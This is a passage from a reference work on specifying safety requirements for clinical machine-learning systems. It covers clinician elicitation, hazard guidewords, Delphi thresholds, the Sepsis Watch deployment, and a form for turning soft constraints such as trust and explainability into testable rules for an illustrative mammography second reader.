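| Outputs that contradict physiology | Count the violations | Clinicians who state the rule and its limits beforehand |
| Weakness on a rare type of case | Show how uncertain the figure is | More cases of that type |
| Low risk that is due to treatment, as with asthma | Very little, if computed on the same records | Knowledge of how patients were treated, a readable model or a trial |
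| Whether clinicians understand the output and rely on it to the right degree | Nothing, if computed from the model's outputs alone | Studies of clinicians using the model |

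## Obtaining requirements from clinicians

Any chest physician could have explained why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records, but few would think to mention it to an engineer building a risk model, because to them it is ordinary practice. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) uses the term tacit knowledge for what people know but don't share with a development team, either because they don't realise they know it or because they struggle to put it into words. Interviews are the usual way to draw it out.

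According to *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026), health professionals usually join a machine learning project after developers have prepared the data, built the model and produced predictions. By then, doctors can object to what the model does but can hardly change its purpose. The paper proposes an earlier requirements stage, in which physicians contribute through meetings and forms.

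### The gap between intention and specification

In Note 5 of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers build and test against. The gap is wide in machine learning because the model takes over judgements that an accountable person used to make. A radiologist can decide whether to recall a woman without being told exactly how suspicious a shadow must look. Similarly, according to Note 12, society lets qualified professionals interpret the criteria for tolerable risk, which are often qualitative, but once a model does part of the job, somebody has to interpret them at the design stage. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to take repeated exchanges between domain experts and developers.

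For the hypothetical second reader, the intention might be "recall if suspicious". A radiologist who follows that rule may lower her threshold for recall when a patient's earlier images looked different, ask for a blurred image to be retaken, or ignore a scar she recognises. Each habit becomes a design decision, such as whether the model receives earlier images and what it does with a blurred one. If nobody makes these decisions, the model's behaviour depends on whatever patterns the training data happen to contain.

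Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that everyone involved, including clinicians, only partly understands what a healthcare machine learning system is meant to do. Asking clinicians to state their requirements will therefore not produce a complete set. People often discover what they require when they face a concrete case, so the useful methods give clinicians concrete cases to consider.

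### Mapping the pathway and choosing the people

NHS Digital advises manufacturers to understand the clinical pathway before they look for hazards, and suggests a flow chart. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, did this for MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds women with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. MammoBot doesn't read images, so its hazards differ from the second reader's, but the same method applies to both. A radiographer helped the team map the existing procedure in workshops, roboticists explained what the machine could do, and the Spinal Injuries Association, a patient charity, described what positioning is like for people with limited mobility. The diagram has eight stages and shows at each decision point what must be true before the process moves on.

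People describing their work in a meeting room tend to simplify it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes a workshop and interviews for an intensive-care decision tool, after which the researchers followed a clinician on rounds to see which factors go into deciding which patient to move out of the unit. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians first imagined deciding drug doses at a large hospital and described their tasks and the people they would talk to. They then saw an AI tool's display and were asked to think aloud, with little prompting. This order is sensible because physicians who see the tool first may describe their work in its terms.

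The people consulted should include those who will act on the output. For the second reader, these are the first human readers, the senior reader who settles disagreements, and the staff who send recall letters. The consultation should also include radiographers, who know which images come out badly. NHS Digital lets a safety lead or the multidisciplinary team choose the professionals for each stage, and accepts that the same person need not take part throughout.

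### Applying the guidewords

SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, is one of six hazard techniques that NHS Digital lists. Analysts take each flow of information in the pathway and ask what would happen if it went wrong in five ways:

- omission: the information never arrives;
- commission: it arrives when nobody needed it;
- early: it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to another event;
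- late: it arrives too late;
- incorrect: it has the wrong value.

For each plausible deviation, they record the causes, the effects, any existing protection and a recommendation. Stefanakos and colleagues also rated severity. "High" means a direct or credible path to patient harm, "medium" a condition that could become unsafe if nobody deals with it, and "low" a contained problem that degrades the service. "Annoyance" covers delays, frustration and mild anxiety.

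Suppose a senior reader decides when the first reader and the model disagree. The flow to examine is the model's recommendation to both readers. The entries are illustrative.

| Guideword | Deviation and effect | Severity | Requirement | Natural number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model can't read the images and returns nothing, and the service takes this as "no recall" | High | The system shall report every unread case, and a second person shall read it | Yes: unreported cases |
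| Commission | The model gives an opinion on images outside its intended use, such as those of women with implants | High | The model shall decline such images | Yes: share it accepts |
| Early | The first reader sees the recommendation before forming her own opinion, so the two are no longer independent | High | The software shall hide the recommendation until she has recorded an opinion | Yes: breaches |
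| Late | The recommendation takes days, and the woman waits for her result | Annoyance | The recommendation shall arrive within 24 hours | Yes: hours |
| Incorrect | The model misses a visible cancer | High | The model shall reach a minimum sensitivity for each listed type of cancer | Yes: sensitivity |
| Incorrect | The model rightly recommends recall but marks a region where the senior reader sees nothing, and she dismisses it | High | The marked region shall let a radiologist recognise the reason | No |
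| Incorrect | The model is wrong, and the senior reader agrees out of habit | High | Readers shall go on overruling the model when the images warrant it | No |

A program can check whether a message exists, when it arrived and whether it matches a known answer, so those requirements are easy to express as numbers. The requirements in the last two rows are harder to quantify because they depend on how a person interprets the message. The table also contains requirements that don't apply to the model, such as hiding the recommendation, which the surrounding software has to do. The first AMLAS stage is meant to separate these from the model's own requirements.

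SHARD's guidewords, applied mechanically to data flows, might not have produced the last row, because agreeing out of habit is a fault in how someone uses the information. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore added a second technique, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts start from the actions people take and ask when each would be unsafe. They identified seven recurring user errors this way, including over-trust in automation.

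After both analyses, the MammoBot team added conditions to all 19 of its original requirements and wrote eight new ones. For example, the robot originally had to help the patient hold a posture to within 5 mm, but the refined requirement lets it assist only once her posture has been stable for a minimum time. One new requirement is that the system clearly indicate when an automated decision is still provisional, and clarity has no natural numerical measure. The team worked from a modelled workflow and a prototype, and its severity ratings are judgements, so nobody yet knows how much harm the new requirements would prevent.

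Soft requirements also dominate in the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, which gives examples of what stakeholders might ask of an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. Clinicians need to stay in charge, perhaps through a manual override. Alerts must keep them aware of what the pump is doing without overloading them. They need to be able to build trust in the AI, and training must address over-reliance on it. The University of York suggests showing stakeholders a prototype and asking how far it meets their requirements, but doesn't consider this sufficient by itself. Much of the remaining work is rewording requirements such as "build trust" so that they can be tested.

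### When clinicians should take part

NHS Digital sets out where clinical input would help in AMLAS, while leaving room for professional judgement.

| AMLAS stage | Activity or document | What clinicians contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Description of the operating environment | A more accurate account of the clinical pathway |
| 1. Scoping | Defining the scope of assurance | Foresight about safety in specific uses |
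| 2. Safety requirements | Developing the ML safety requirements | Requirements tied to a clinical context, such as explainability of the output |
| 3. Data management | Validating the data | A clinical view on whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 6. Deployment | Testing the integration | A view on whether clinical practice satisfies the requirements |
| 6. Deployment | Operational scenarios | Descriptions of specific healthcare uses |

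NHS Digital separately wants clinicians to help identify hazards before stage 1 begins. But the table has no entry for stage 4, model learning, or stage 5, verification. That may be adequate for sensitivity, which engineers can compute without a doctor, but it suits soft constraints poorly. Radiologists who asked at stage 2 for a recognisable region would first judge the regions at stage 6, when the model is already part of a larger system and hard to change. They should judge examples during verification. The table also omits validation of the requirements themselves, although Hawkins and colleagues name expert review as one of the two usual methods for it, alongside simulating a system that obeys the requirements.

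### Handling disagreement

One radiologist may want the second reader to mark everything odd, while another may find the marks distracting. In structured expert elicitation, experts answer the same questions separately before anyone combines their answers. The best-known method in medicine is Delphi, which *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* traces to the American military in the 1950s. It was meant to avoid round-table discussions in which the strongest personalities prevail. Experts answer anonymously, see the organisers' summary of the group's answers, and answer again, repeating the process until they reach consensus. There is no agreed definition of consensus, so the organisers should fix one in advance, but a systematic review cited in the same paper found that most Delphi studies had no formal criterion.

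Two studies on AI in healthcare set numerical thresholds for deciding which items to keep. In *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students*, 32 experts rated items from 1 to 5 over two rounds, and all of them answered both times. To be kept, an item needed a mean rating of at least 4.0 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* reports a two-round Delphi study from early 2025 in which a recommendation needed a rating of 4 or 5 from at least 80% of participants. The organisers noted the items that fell short but left them out of the final recommendations.

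These rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose eight of ten clinicians rate a requirement 5 and the other two rate it 1. The requirement has 80% agreement, so it is kept under the second rule. The mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.38, so it is dropped under the first rule.

For safety work, neither result should end the discussion. The two dissenters may be the nurses who answer the alerts, and a vote can't determine whether a hazard exists. Delphi is good for settling preferences and priorities, but an objection based on a specific way a patient could be harmed belongs in the hazard table whatever the percentages.

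In the modified Delphi study described in *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, the researcher drafted the first questions from the literature and the panel refined them. This saves the panel's time, but people who edit an existing list are less likely to raise something that isn't on it.

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, took the opposite approach at Geneva University Hospitals. Their 31 participants included health professionals, software developers, students, patients and carers, who met in mixed groups and argued openly. The first of six workshops used open questions and no framework. Of the 29 people who answered a questionnaire at the outset, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency but 25 rated it important or very important, so a high rating alone does not amount to a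 requirement.

The researchers cut 26 candidate indicators of transparency to 18, which each participant in the later workshops sorted by importance. The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked first, with 84% calling it essential, compared with 4% for indicators of environmental impact. Participants then rated the minimum transparency they would accept in five uses of AI. This minimum rose from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for one that influences treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do barely changed these ratings.

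In the last workshop, groups judged concrete proposals. Of 151 evaluations, 79 accepted the proposal as it stood, 44 flagged it for discussion, 26 sent it back for rework and two rejected it. One rejected proposal would have recorded the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, which seems like something a supporter of transparency would want. Support for a right to human contact weakened in the highest-stakes uses because participants doubted that a hospital could provide it. A questionnaire about principles would not have revealed either result. However, the results reflect the stated preferences of volunteers at one hospital, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer the procedure for reuse rather than the figures.

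### What changed in Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch is a deep learning system that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The model updates each patient's risk every hour. Elsewhere in the hospital, a nurse from the rapid response team, which normally attends deteriorating patients, monitors the results and phones the emergency physician. Clinicians chose this arrangement because an earlier alert system had worn out front-line staff without improving outcomes.

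Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses in the first months of use. Between them, the two papers report these changes, among others:

| Earlier design | Design after staff took part |
|---|---|
| A "snooze" setting hid a patient for 12 hours | Every patient stays visible |
| The nurse asked a charge nurse to pass on reminders about treatment | The nurse phones the bedside nurse directly |
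| The screen flagged only completed tests and treatments | It also flags those that someone has ordered |
| The nurse phoned about every patient with sepsis or at high risk | No call is needed if the physician has clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment |
| The display gave prominence to trend lines of risk | The display plays them down |

These changes altered how the model's output reached people, not the model itself, which suggests that a manufacturer who asks clinicians only about the model will miss much of what they need. The threshold did depend on staff, because the team considered positive predictive value and the number of alerts when setting it. Although alert fatigue has no natural measure, a workable limit on alerts can be given as a number, and the team agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was ideal for one nurse.

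Clinicians at Duke disagreed about interpretability. Clinical leaders gave it low priority and were willing to trade it for performance, since sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. But some physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they needed to know how and why the model had reached a prediction. They asked the nurses on the phone, who couldn't tell them. The leaders were considering how to treat a patient with sepsis, while the physicians were still deciding whether to believe that the patient had it. A requirements exercise that consulted only the leaders would have dropped interpretability.

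One physician at Duke complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, they got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model used clinicians' own actions as inputs because these had improved its measured performance, but this probably also led to calls telling physicians what they already suspected. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness with antibiotics.

Both papers come from people close to the project. Eight of the interview study's nine authors also wrote the paper on building the system, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design it. The papers give good evidence that consulting staff changed the tool, but neither reports whether patients did better.

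### What clinicians say, what they did and what guidelines prescribe

Before Duke's emergency department adopted Sepsis Watch, 1,377 of its patients developed sepsis over six months. American quality rules call for antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 51% of these patients got all three in time. A developer who takes the rules as the requirement will count the other cases as failures, and a model trained to imitate the records will reproduce them. Asking the physicians might reveal that some delays were oversights and others deliberate. The Duke team used the rules as its target but also planned to measure overtreatment, since giving antibiotics early in sepsis may not improve outcomes.

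Asking clinicians is the only direct way to learn what they want, but they may be answering questions about a tool they have never used. Their answers also go out of date. *AI and clinicians growing together* compares a 2025 survey with one from 2020 and reports a shift in emphasis from drug dosing and risk estimates towards diagnosis. The later survey covered more countries and professions, so part of the difference may be due to who answered.

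Records show what clinicians did under real pressure, but not what they saw. Habli and colleagues give the example of unmeasured fluid loss, such as sweat. A system that reads only the records might recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see the patient already has too much. A doctor may also ignore a strange blood result because the sample was probably bad, and the record will contain the result but not the reason for ignoring it.

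Even a clear pattern in the records can be ambiguous. Clinicians often leave a treatment unchanged when the patient's condition changes, and Habli and colleagues note that this inertia may not always be harmful. AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends sepsis treatment, ignored the patient's earlier states and could therefore suggest sudden changes in the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers later analysed this hazard in detail. The clinicians who gave the doses are the people to ask whether they kept them steady out of laziness or prudence.

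Guidelines are useful because someone has already weighed the evidence and written down the result, but the evidence can change. Sepsis treatment in intensive care traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but according to Habli and colleagues, it is gradually becoming clear that a single target doesn't suit every patient. A requirement copied from a guideline therefore needs a date and somebody responsible for reviewing it.

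The three sources are probably best used to find cases where they conflict, which can then be discussed with clinicians. Clinicians can answer "Antibiotics were due by noon under the guideline. Why did you give them at three?" much more easily than "What do you require of a model?"

### Time, representativeness and patients

Clinicians' time is scarce, which is a serious objection to consulting them. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding trainees. But that includes the engineering, and obtaining requirements can take far less time. The six Geneva workshops lasted about an hour each, with 20 to 29 people at each, so they took between 120 and 174 hours of participants' time, not counting the questionnaires and the organisers' work.

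Language models might reduce the burden. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes early experiments in which panels assisted by language models agreed faster and tired less. It also describes warnings about the models' biases and the continuing need for human foresight. It seems reasonable to have a model reword statements between rounds, but not to have it replace the clinicians, because tacit knowledge is by definition what people haven't written down. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* concludes that models trained on existing text are likely to be inaccurate about such knowledge.

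Panels are also unrepresentative. In the Chinese study, 30 of the 32 experts held senior titles, and the Geneva participants were volunteers. To find hazards, a team needs variety more than proportional representation, since one night nurse who has seen a message go astray can add a row to the table. But when the question is how many healthy women the service should recall to find one more cancer, an unrepresentative panel biases the answer, so the team needs a broader sample or a body with the authority to decide.

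Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed no patients, an omission that is harder to excuse. Clinicians can speak for patients on many points, but severity ratings are an exception. The late result in the hazard table counts as an "annoyance" on the MammoBot scale, but a woman who has waited two weeks to hear whether she has cancer might rate it as more severe. Stefanakos and colleagues say that non-physical harm can extend to deep distress, and propose working with patients and clinicians to give it more than one level. Geneva's 31 participants included six patient, carer and parent partners, whose views on consent influenced the requirements for particular uses. Even a group that small can dispute a rating before it becomes a requirement, though it can't represent everyone a hospital treats.

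## Writing a soft constraint so that it can be checked

Developers who consult clinicians are often left with statements such as "radiologists should trust the model" and "the output should be explainable", which everyone can agree with but which can't be tested as written. Software engineers have had this problem since the 1970s with security, usability and similar qualities, which they call non-functional requirements. Their methods don't fit machine learning exactly, but most parts of them are useful.

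### Softgoals

Chung, Mylopoulos and colleagues, in *The NFR Framework in Action*, treat such a quality as a softgoal, a goal that a design can meet well enough but that nobody can prove it has met. They take the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who used "satisficing" for settling on a good enough solution, even if a better one may exist.

Their example is a system for managing credit card accounts, which should be secure. People mean different things by "secure", so the developer first breaks the softgoal into smaller ones: the account data should be accurate and complete, confidential, and available when needed. The developer then lists design features that might help, such as asking customers for a PIN, a signature or additional identification, and notes which softgoals each feature helps and which it harms. Additional identification, for example, makes the accounts less pleasant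 to use. The developer chooses among the features, records the reason beside each choice, and works back up to judge whether the accounts are now secure enough. Software can help with this last step, but the developer stays in control.

A team could treat the explainability of the invented second reader the same way. Marking a region on the mammogram helps a radiologist see the reason for a recall, but it may also draw her attention away from the rest of the image. Writing down both effects is useful, but it doesn't define when the marks are good enough.

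Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, try to close that gap. Mylopoulos is also one of the authors. They rewrite each requirement as a quality of some subject that must fall within a stated range, so that "search results in an acceptable time" becomes a search time of at most eight seconds. If the result is too strict to be realistic, the analyst can loosen it in three ways:

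- universality, the share of cases in which the requirement must hold;
- gradability, how nearly it must hold in each case;
- agreement, the share of observers who must accept that it holds.

Agreement matters most for soft constraints. For example, "The interface shall be appealing" becomes "80% of callers and supervisors shall agree that the interface is appealing".

Li and colleagues also examined 370 non-functional requirements from 15 software projects, splitting them into 481 statements. They judged 143 of these vague and separately counted 86 that nobody could satisfy in practice, mostly because they required something in every case. Thirty-six statements were subjective, but only 16 of the 481 mentioned agreement between observers, even implicitly. Requirements that nobody can check are evidently not limited to healthcare. For requirements that allow no exceptions, Li and colleagues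 suggest asking the person who wants the requirement whether they could accept less, and how much less.

### Fit criteria, tolerances and sentence templates

*Mastering the Requirements Process* (Robertson and Robertson, 2012) gives the example of a requirement for a rope "of a suitable size". No tester can tell whether a given rope meets this requirement. The book recommends adding a fit criterion, which is a measurement that lets people test the result without relying on personal opinion.

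*Atomic Requirements* (Robertson and Robertson, 2009) describes a card that records a requirement's fit criterion, the reason for the requirement, who raised it, which other requirements it conflicts with, and its history, which may include who approved it. In the paper's example, a chief librarian wants the system to identify all outstanding books on loan to a borrower. The fit criterion defines these as loans whose expiry date is today or earlier, so a book due back today counts. The librarian's original sentence had left that open, and much of the value of a fit criterion comes from forcing small decisions like this.

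Some requirements need a tolerance. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) presents a language for writing requirements for software that has to adapt to changing surroundings, such as the control system of a smart home. The analyst first decides whether a requirement must always hold. Requirements that must, such as safety properties, stay unchanged. The analyst may loosen the others with a fixed phrase such as "as close as possible to" or "as many as possible", but must also list what the system can observe about its surroundings and which other requirements the loosening affects.

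Fuzzy logic gives these phrases a mathematical meaning by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For "roughly 2", Whittle and colleagues let the degree rise in a straight line from 0 at 1.5 to 1 at 2, then fall in a straight line to 0 at 2.5, so 1.75 is roughly 2 to a degree of 0.5. The method needs something a developer can count or time, such as the share of healthy women whom the second reader recalls. It can't be applied to "as much trust as possible", which doesn't specify a quantity.

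Other engineers have focused on how each requirement is worded. In *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009) argue that people usually write requirements in unrestricted natural language, which is inherently imprecise, and that the resulting problems spread to the more detailed requirements derived from them. EARS provides a small set of sentence patterns. Glinz's lecture course *Requirements Engineering I* lists five, shown here with invented examples for breast screening.

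| Pattern | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Always | The system shall keep a record of every recommendation. |
| When an event occurs | When the model recommends recall, the system shall mark the region behind the recommendation. |
| If something unwanted happens | If the model cannot read an image, then the system shall report the case as unread. |
| While a state lasts | While the first reader has not recorded an opinion, the system shall hide the model's recommendation. |
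| Where a feature is present | Where the service stores earlier mammograms, the system shall display them beside the new ones. |

The patterns make it hard to forget the circumstances in which a requirement applies, but *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) finds them insufficient for machine learning. The York team includes several people who wrote AMLAS, which they now say offers only high-level guidance on how to write such requirements. Their case is a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. In EARS form, the requirement would be that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall pass their positions to the next component. An ordinary program either does this or has a bug, but a learned model will sometimes get the positions wrong. The requirement doesn't specify how often it may do so,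 by how much, for how long, or on what kind of road.

Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore add slots for the context, the condition, a metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs to judge it over, the permitted failure probability and the required confidence. One of their requirements allows the car's estimated position to be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive camera frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour. They leave the confidence slot for later work.

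This is a clear improvement for sensitivity but doesn't directly help with trust. The metric has to be a measurable quantity linked to the model's output, and a radiologist's trust isn't one.

### A form with eight fields

The form below combines these sources and was written for this reference. It is not a published standard, and no manufacturer has tried it on a product. It keeps the context and acceptance criterion from York but replaces the metric with an observable behaviour.

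| Field | What to write | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard addressed | How a breach could lead to patient harm | AMLAS, and the reason on Robertson and Robertson's card |
| User | The person who needs the property | NHS Digital's warning that definitions depend on the user |
| Clinical situation | When, where and under what pressure it applies | The EARS patterns, and the context and condition in Shahbeigi and colleagues |
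| Observable behaviour wanted | What an onlooker would see if the requirement were met | The system response in EARS |
| Permitted exceptions | Cases in which a departure is acceptable | Whittle and colleagues on what may be relaxed, and universality in Li and colleagues |
| Evidence | What the team will collect, and how | The fit criterion |
| Acceptance rule | The result that counts as a pass, fixed before testing | The fit criterion, and the acceptance criterion in Shahbeigi and colleagues |
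| Who decides | A named role that judges the evidence | The approver on the card, and the developer's judgement in Chung and colleagues |

The acceptance rule can be qualitative, but the team has to set it before anyone sees the results. NHS Digital wants manufacturers to satisfy soft constraints by "set criteria which may be largely qualitative". For example, the rule could require two of three independent radiologists to find the marked regions understandable and to give written reasons.

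### "Radiologists should trust the model"

Trust is NHS Digital's example of a soft constraint. A manufacturer who took it literally might ask radiologists how much they trust the model acting as second reader, and try to raise the score. For illustration, suppose that 100 women with cancer have their cases sent to a senior reader because the first reader and the model disagree. The model correctly recommends recall for 60 of them and wrongly recommends no recall for the other 40. On her own, the senior reader would spot 80% of the cancers in each group.

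If she follows the model without looking in a share t of the cases and otherwise relies on her own reading, the share of cancers she finds is

(1 − t) × a + t × p

where a is her own accuracy, 0.8, and p is the share of these cases in which the model is right, 0.6. Because p is smaller than a, every increase in t costs cancers.

| Illustrative senior reader | Agrees with the model | Cancers found |
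|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 56 of 100 | 80 |
| Follows it blindly in 27% of cases | 68 of 100 | about 75 |
| Always follows it | 100 of 100 | 60 |
| Keeps her own correct readings and adopts the model's correct ones | 68 of 100 | 92 |

The reader who uses the model well finds 17 more cancers than the one who follows it blindly about a quarter of the time, but both agree with it equally often. Counting agreements therefore cannot distinguish the two readers, and a questionnaire about trust probably couldn't either.

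With a better model, blind trust can be an improvement. If the model were right about 90 of the 100 women, a reader who always followed it would find 90 cancers instead of 80, though she would still miss eight that she would have found herself. A hospital can't tell which situation it is in from the model's overall sensitivity, because the senior reader sees only cases on which somebody disagreed with the model.

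The clinicians presumably wanted radiologists to use the model when it is right without losing their own judgement when it is wrong. The obvious hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. NHS Digital lists this among the human factors for which manufacturers should consider safety requirements. The rewritten requirement is that when the model wrongly recommends no recall, a senior reader who has already reached the correct reading shall keep it.

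| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard addressed | The service fails to recall a woman with a visible cancer, because the senior reader gives up her own correct reading in favour of the model's. |
| User | The senior reader who settles disagreements between the first reader and the model. |
| Clinical situation | A routine session at normal speed. The first reader recommends recall and the model doesn't. The senior reader records her own reading before she sees either opinion. |
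| Observable behaviour wanted | If she recorded "recall" and the woman has cancer, her final decision is also "recall". |
| Permitted exceptions | She may change her mind because of information she did not have before, such as earlier images that show the same shadow unchanged for years. She notes the reason. The model's disagreement is not a reason. |
| Evidence | A session with past cases whose outcome is known, including enough on which the model was wrong. The software logs each reading before and after she sees the recommendation. |
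| Acceptance rule | Out of 200 correct "recall" readings on cases that the model got wrong, readers abandon no more than 10 without a permitted exception. |
| Who decides | The hospital's clinical safety officer, advised by two radiologists who did not help to build the model. The manufacturer supplies the results but has no vote. |

Ten abandoned readings in 200 is 5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%. Anyone who agrees to the rule therefore accepts that the true rate could be nearly one in ten. The rate may be slightly higher than that, because the calculation treats all 200 readings as independent, and readings by the same radiologist are not. With only 20 readings, one abandoned reading would also be 5%, but the interval would extend to about 25%.

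A reader who ignored the model altogether would meet this requirement perfectly, so a manufacturer could meet it by making the model too unconvincing to influence readers. The illustrative service would then find 80 cancers instead of the 92 it could have found. The requirement therefore needs a second one alongside it, on a separate form, for cases in which the model is right and the reader is at first wrong. Together, the two forms come close to the intended meaning of "trust".

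Both requirements concern the radiologist and the model together, so the team still has to derive what the model itself must do. It might have to put a recognisable mark on the image, or give a warning when an image differs from those in the training data.

### "The output should be explainable"

A radiologist and a patient could both ask for this, about the same recommendation, and need completely different things. The entries are again illustrative.

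| Field | For the radiologist | For the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard addressed | She cannot see what the model has found, dismisses it as a false alarm, and a cancer goes undiagnosed. | A woman doesn't understand why the service has recalled her and stays away from the further tests. |
| User | The senior reader | Women invited for screening, including those who read little English |
| Clinical situation | The model recommends recall, the first reader doesn't, and she has a few minutes. | She is at home with a letter and has nobody to ask. |
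| Observable behaviour wanted | From the marked region, she describes the feature that could justify a recall. | She can say in her own words that part of the image needs another look, that most recalled women don't have cancer, and that she should attend. |
| Permitted exceptions | The finding is a difference between the two breasts, so no single region shows it. The system then reports this. | A woman who has asked for a phone call gets one in place of the letter. |
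| Evidence | Readers' descriptions of 100 past cancers that the model found, which two other radiologists compare with the biopsy records | Interviews with 50 women who have just read the letter |
| Acceptance rule | The description matches the recorded cancer in at least 90 cases. | At least 45 women give all three points, and none concludes that she can ignore the letter. |
| Who decides | The lead radiologist | The head of the screening service, together with patient representatives |

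The mark on the image would be useless to most patients, and the letter wouldn't help the radiologist work out where to look. A manufacturer could pass only one of these tests and still truthfully claim that the output is "explainable" to somebody, which is the ambiguity NHS Digital warns about. The requirement for patients applies to whoever writes the letters, not to the model.

Filling in the form also guards against specifying a solution too early. An engineer might have written that the system shall display a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In an article for InformIT, the Robertsons warn that the solutions people presume at this stage usually don't solve the problem, and that people then blame the rework on "changing requirements" when nobody had found the right requirement to begin with. A heat map may be the best way to help the radiologist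 describe the feature, but if it isn't, a system required only to display one will still pass its test.

### Four ways the writing goes wrong

Some properties aren't linked to any hazard. Anyone filling in the first field for such a property will be unable to finish the sentence "if this fails, a patient could be harmed because". The property may still be easy to measure. For example, a program can check that predicted diabetes risk is never lower over a longer period, but breaches of that rule probably do little harm. Giunchiglia and colleagues, who tested it, also discuss models that label what a car's camera sees, which should satisfy 243 logical rules. At least 89% of the predictions broke one or more of these rules, whatever threshold the researchers chose. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and breaking it could lead directly to an accident. The diabetes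 and traffic light rules are logically of the same kind, and only the hazard shows that the traffic light rule deserves more effort.

A property with an empty first field may still be important. The team may not have understood the clinician who asked for it, which is a good reason to record who that was. If the clinician can't name a hazard either, the property can remain an ordinary wish about the product, outside the safety case.

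Differences in vocabulary are harder to notice, because clinicians and engineers can agree on a word in a meeting while understanding it differently. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 163 papers and describes the gaps in meaning between fields as a major challenge. Its summary of each profession's concerns lists "explainability" under data scientists, next to model performance. The nearest entry under domain experts, a group that would include clinicians, is "data explanation", which seems to mean that the experts explain the data to everyone else. So data scientists may expect the model to provide the explanation, while clinicians may expect to provide it themselves.

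Even plain words can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues found four readings of a requirement that an interface "shall have standard menu buttons", depending on whether there must be buttons at all and whether all or only some must be standard. The easiest way to expose such differences is to have a radiologist and an engineer separately mark which of the same ten outputs meet the requirement, then compare their answers. If they disagree about four of the ten, the requirement's terms need defining before anyone builds anything. Robertson and Robertson keep a dictionary of every term used in a project's requirements for much the same reason.

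Proxies are harder to deal with. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that a model can satisfy without fulfilling the intention behind it. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained models to detect the disease on chest scans, using a common set of children's scans as the examples without Covid. The models learned to tell adults from children. Such a model would appear to detect Covid very well if it were tested on data put together in the same way.

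Proxies for soft constraints fail in the same way. Suppose the acceptance rule requires 80% of radiologists to agree that the marked regions look sensible. Li and colleagues compare agreement with precision in measurement, the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result. The comparison also shows the rule's weakness, because a scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is precise but wrong. Radiologists may agree that a mark looks sensible even though the model's score came from something else, such as a label in the corner of the image. A rule that readers must overrule the model in at least 5% of cases is worse still, because they can meet it by overruling the model when it is right.

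To find a bad proxy before testing, a team can ask someone to invent a model or a reader that passes the rule but that no clinician would accept. This was easy for the first version of the trust requirement, which a reader could pass by ignoring the model. If an example is easy to invent, the rule needs a second measure that the same trick would make worse. Some bad proxies will get past this exercise and show up only later, when the number improves from one version to the next but clinicians who look at individual cases see no difference. The team can notice this only if someone keeps reviewing individual cases after the number has been agreed.

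Finally, a soft constraint may lack an acceptance rule. For example, a team might require a model that recommends drug doses in sepsis to be "close to clinical practice" without specifying which clinicians' practice, in what respect, or how close. If nobody can describe a result that would fail the constraint, it has this fault.

Writing a soft constraint in a formal language doesn't guarantee that it can be checked. In RELAX, the degree to which an "as early as possible" requirement is satisfied falls as time passes but never reaches zero, so technically no delay is a breach. Whittle and colleagues apply their language to a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure who has to drink enough. They call her minimum intake life-critical, but relax the requirement so that the home must keep her as close as possible to the minimum and reach it "eventually". A home that left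 Mary short of water for a week could satisfy both clauses. They clearly don't intend this, since they add that her health would be in danger if the minimum were never reached. A deadline in hours, agreed with her doctor, would have made their intention part of the requirement.

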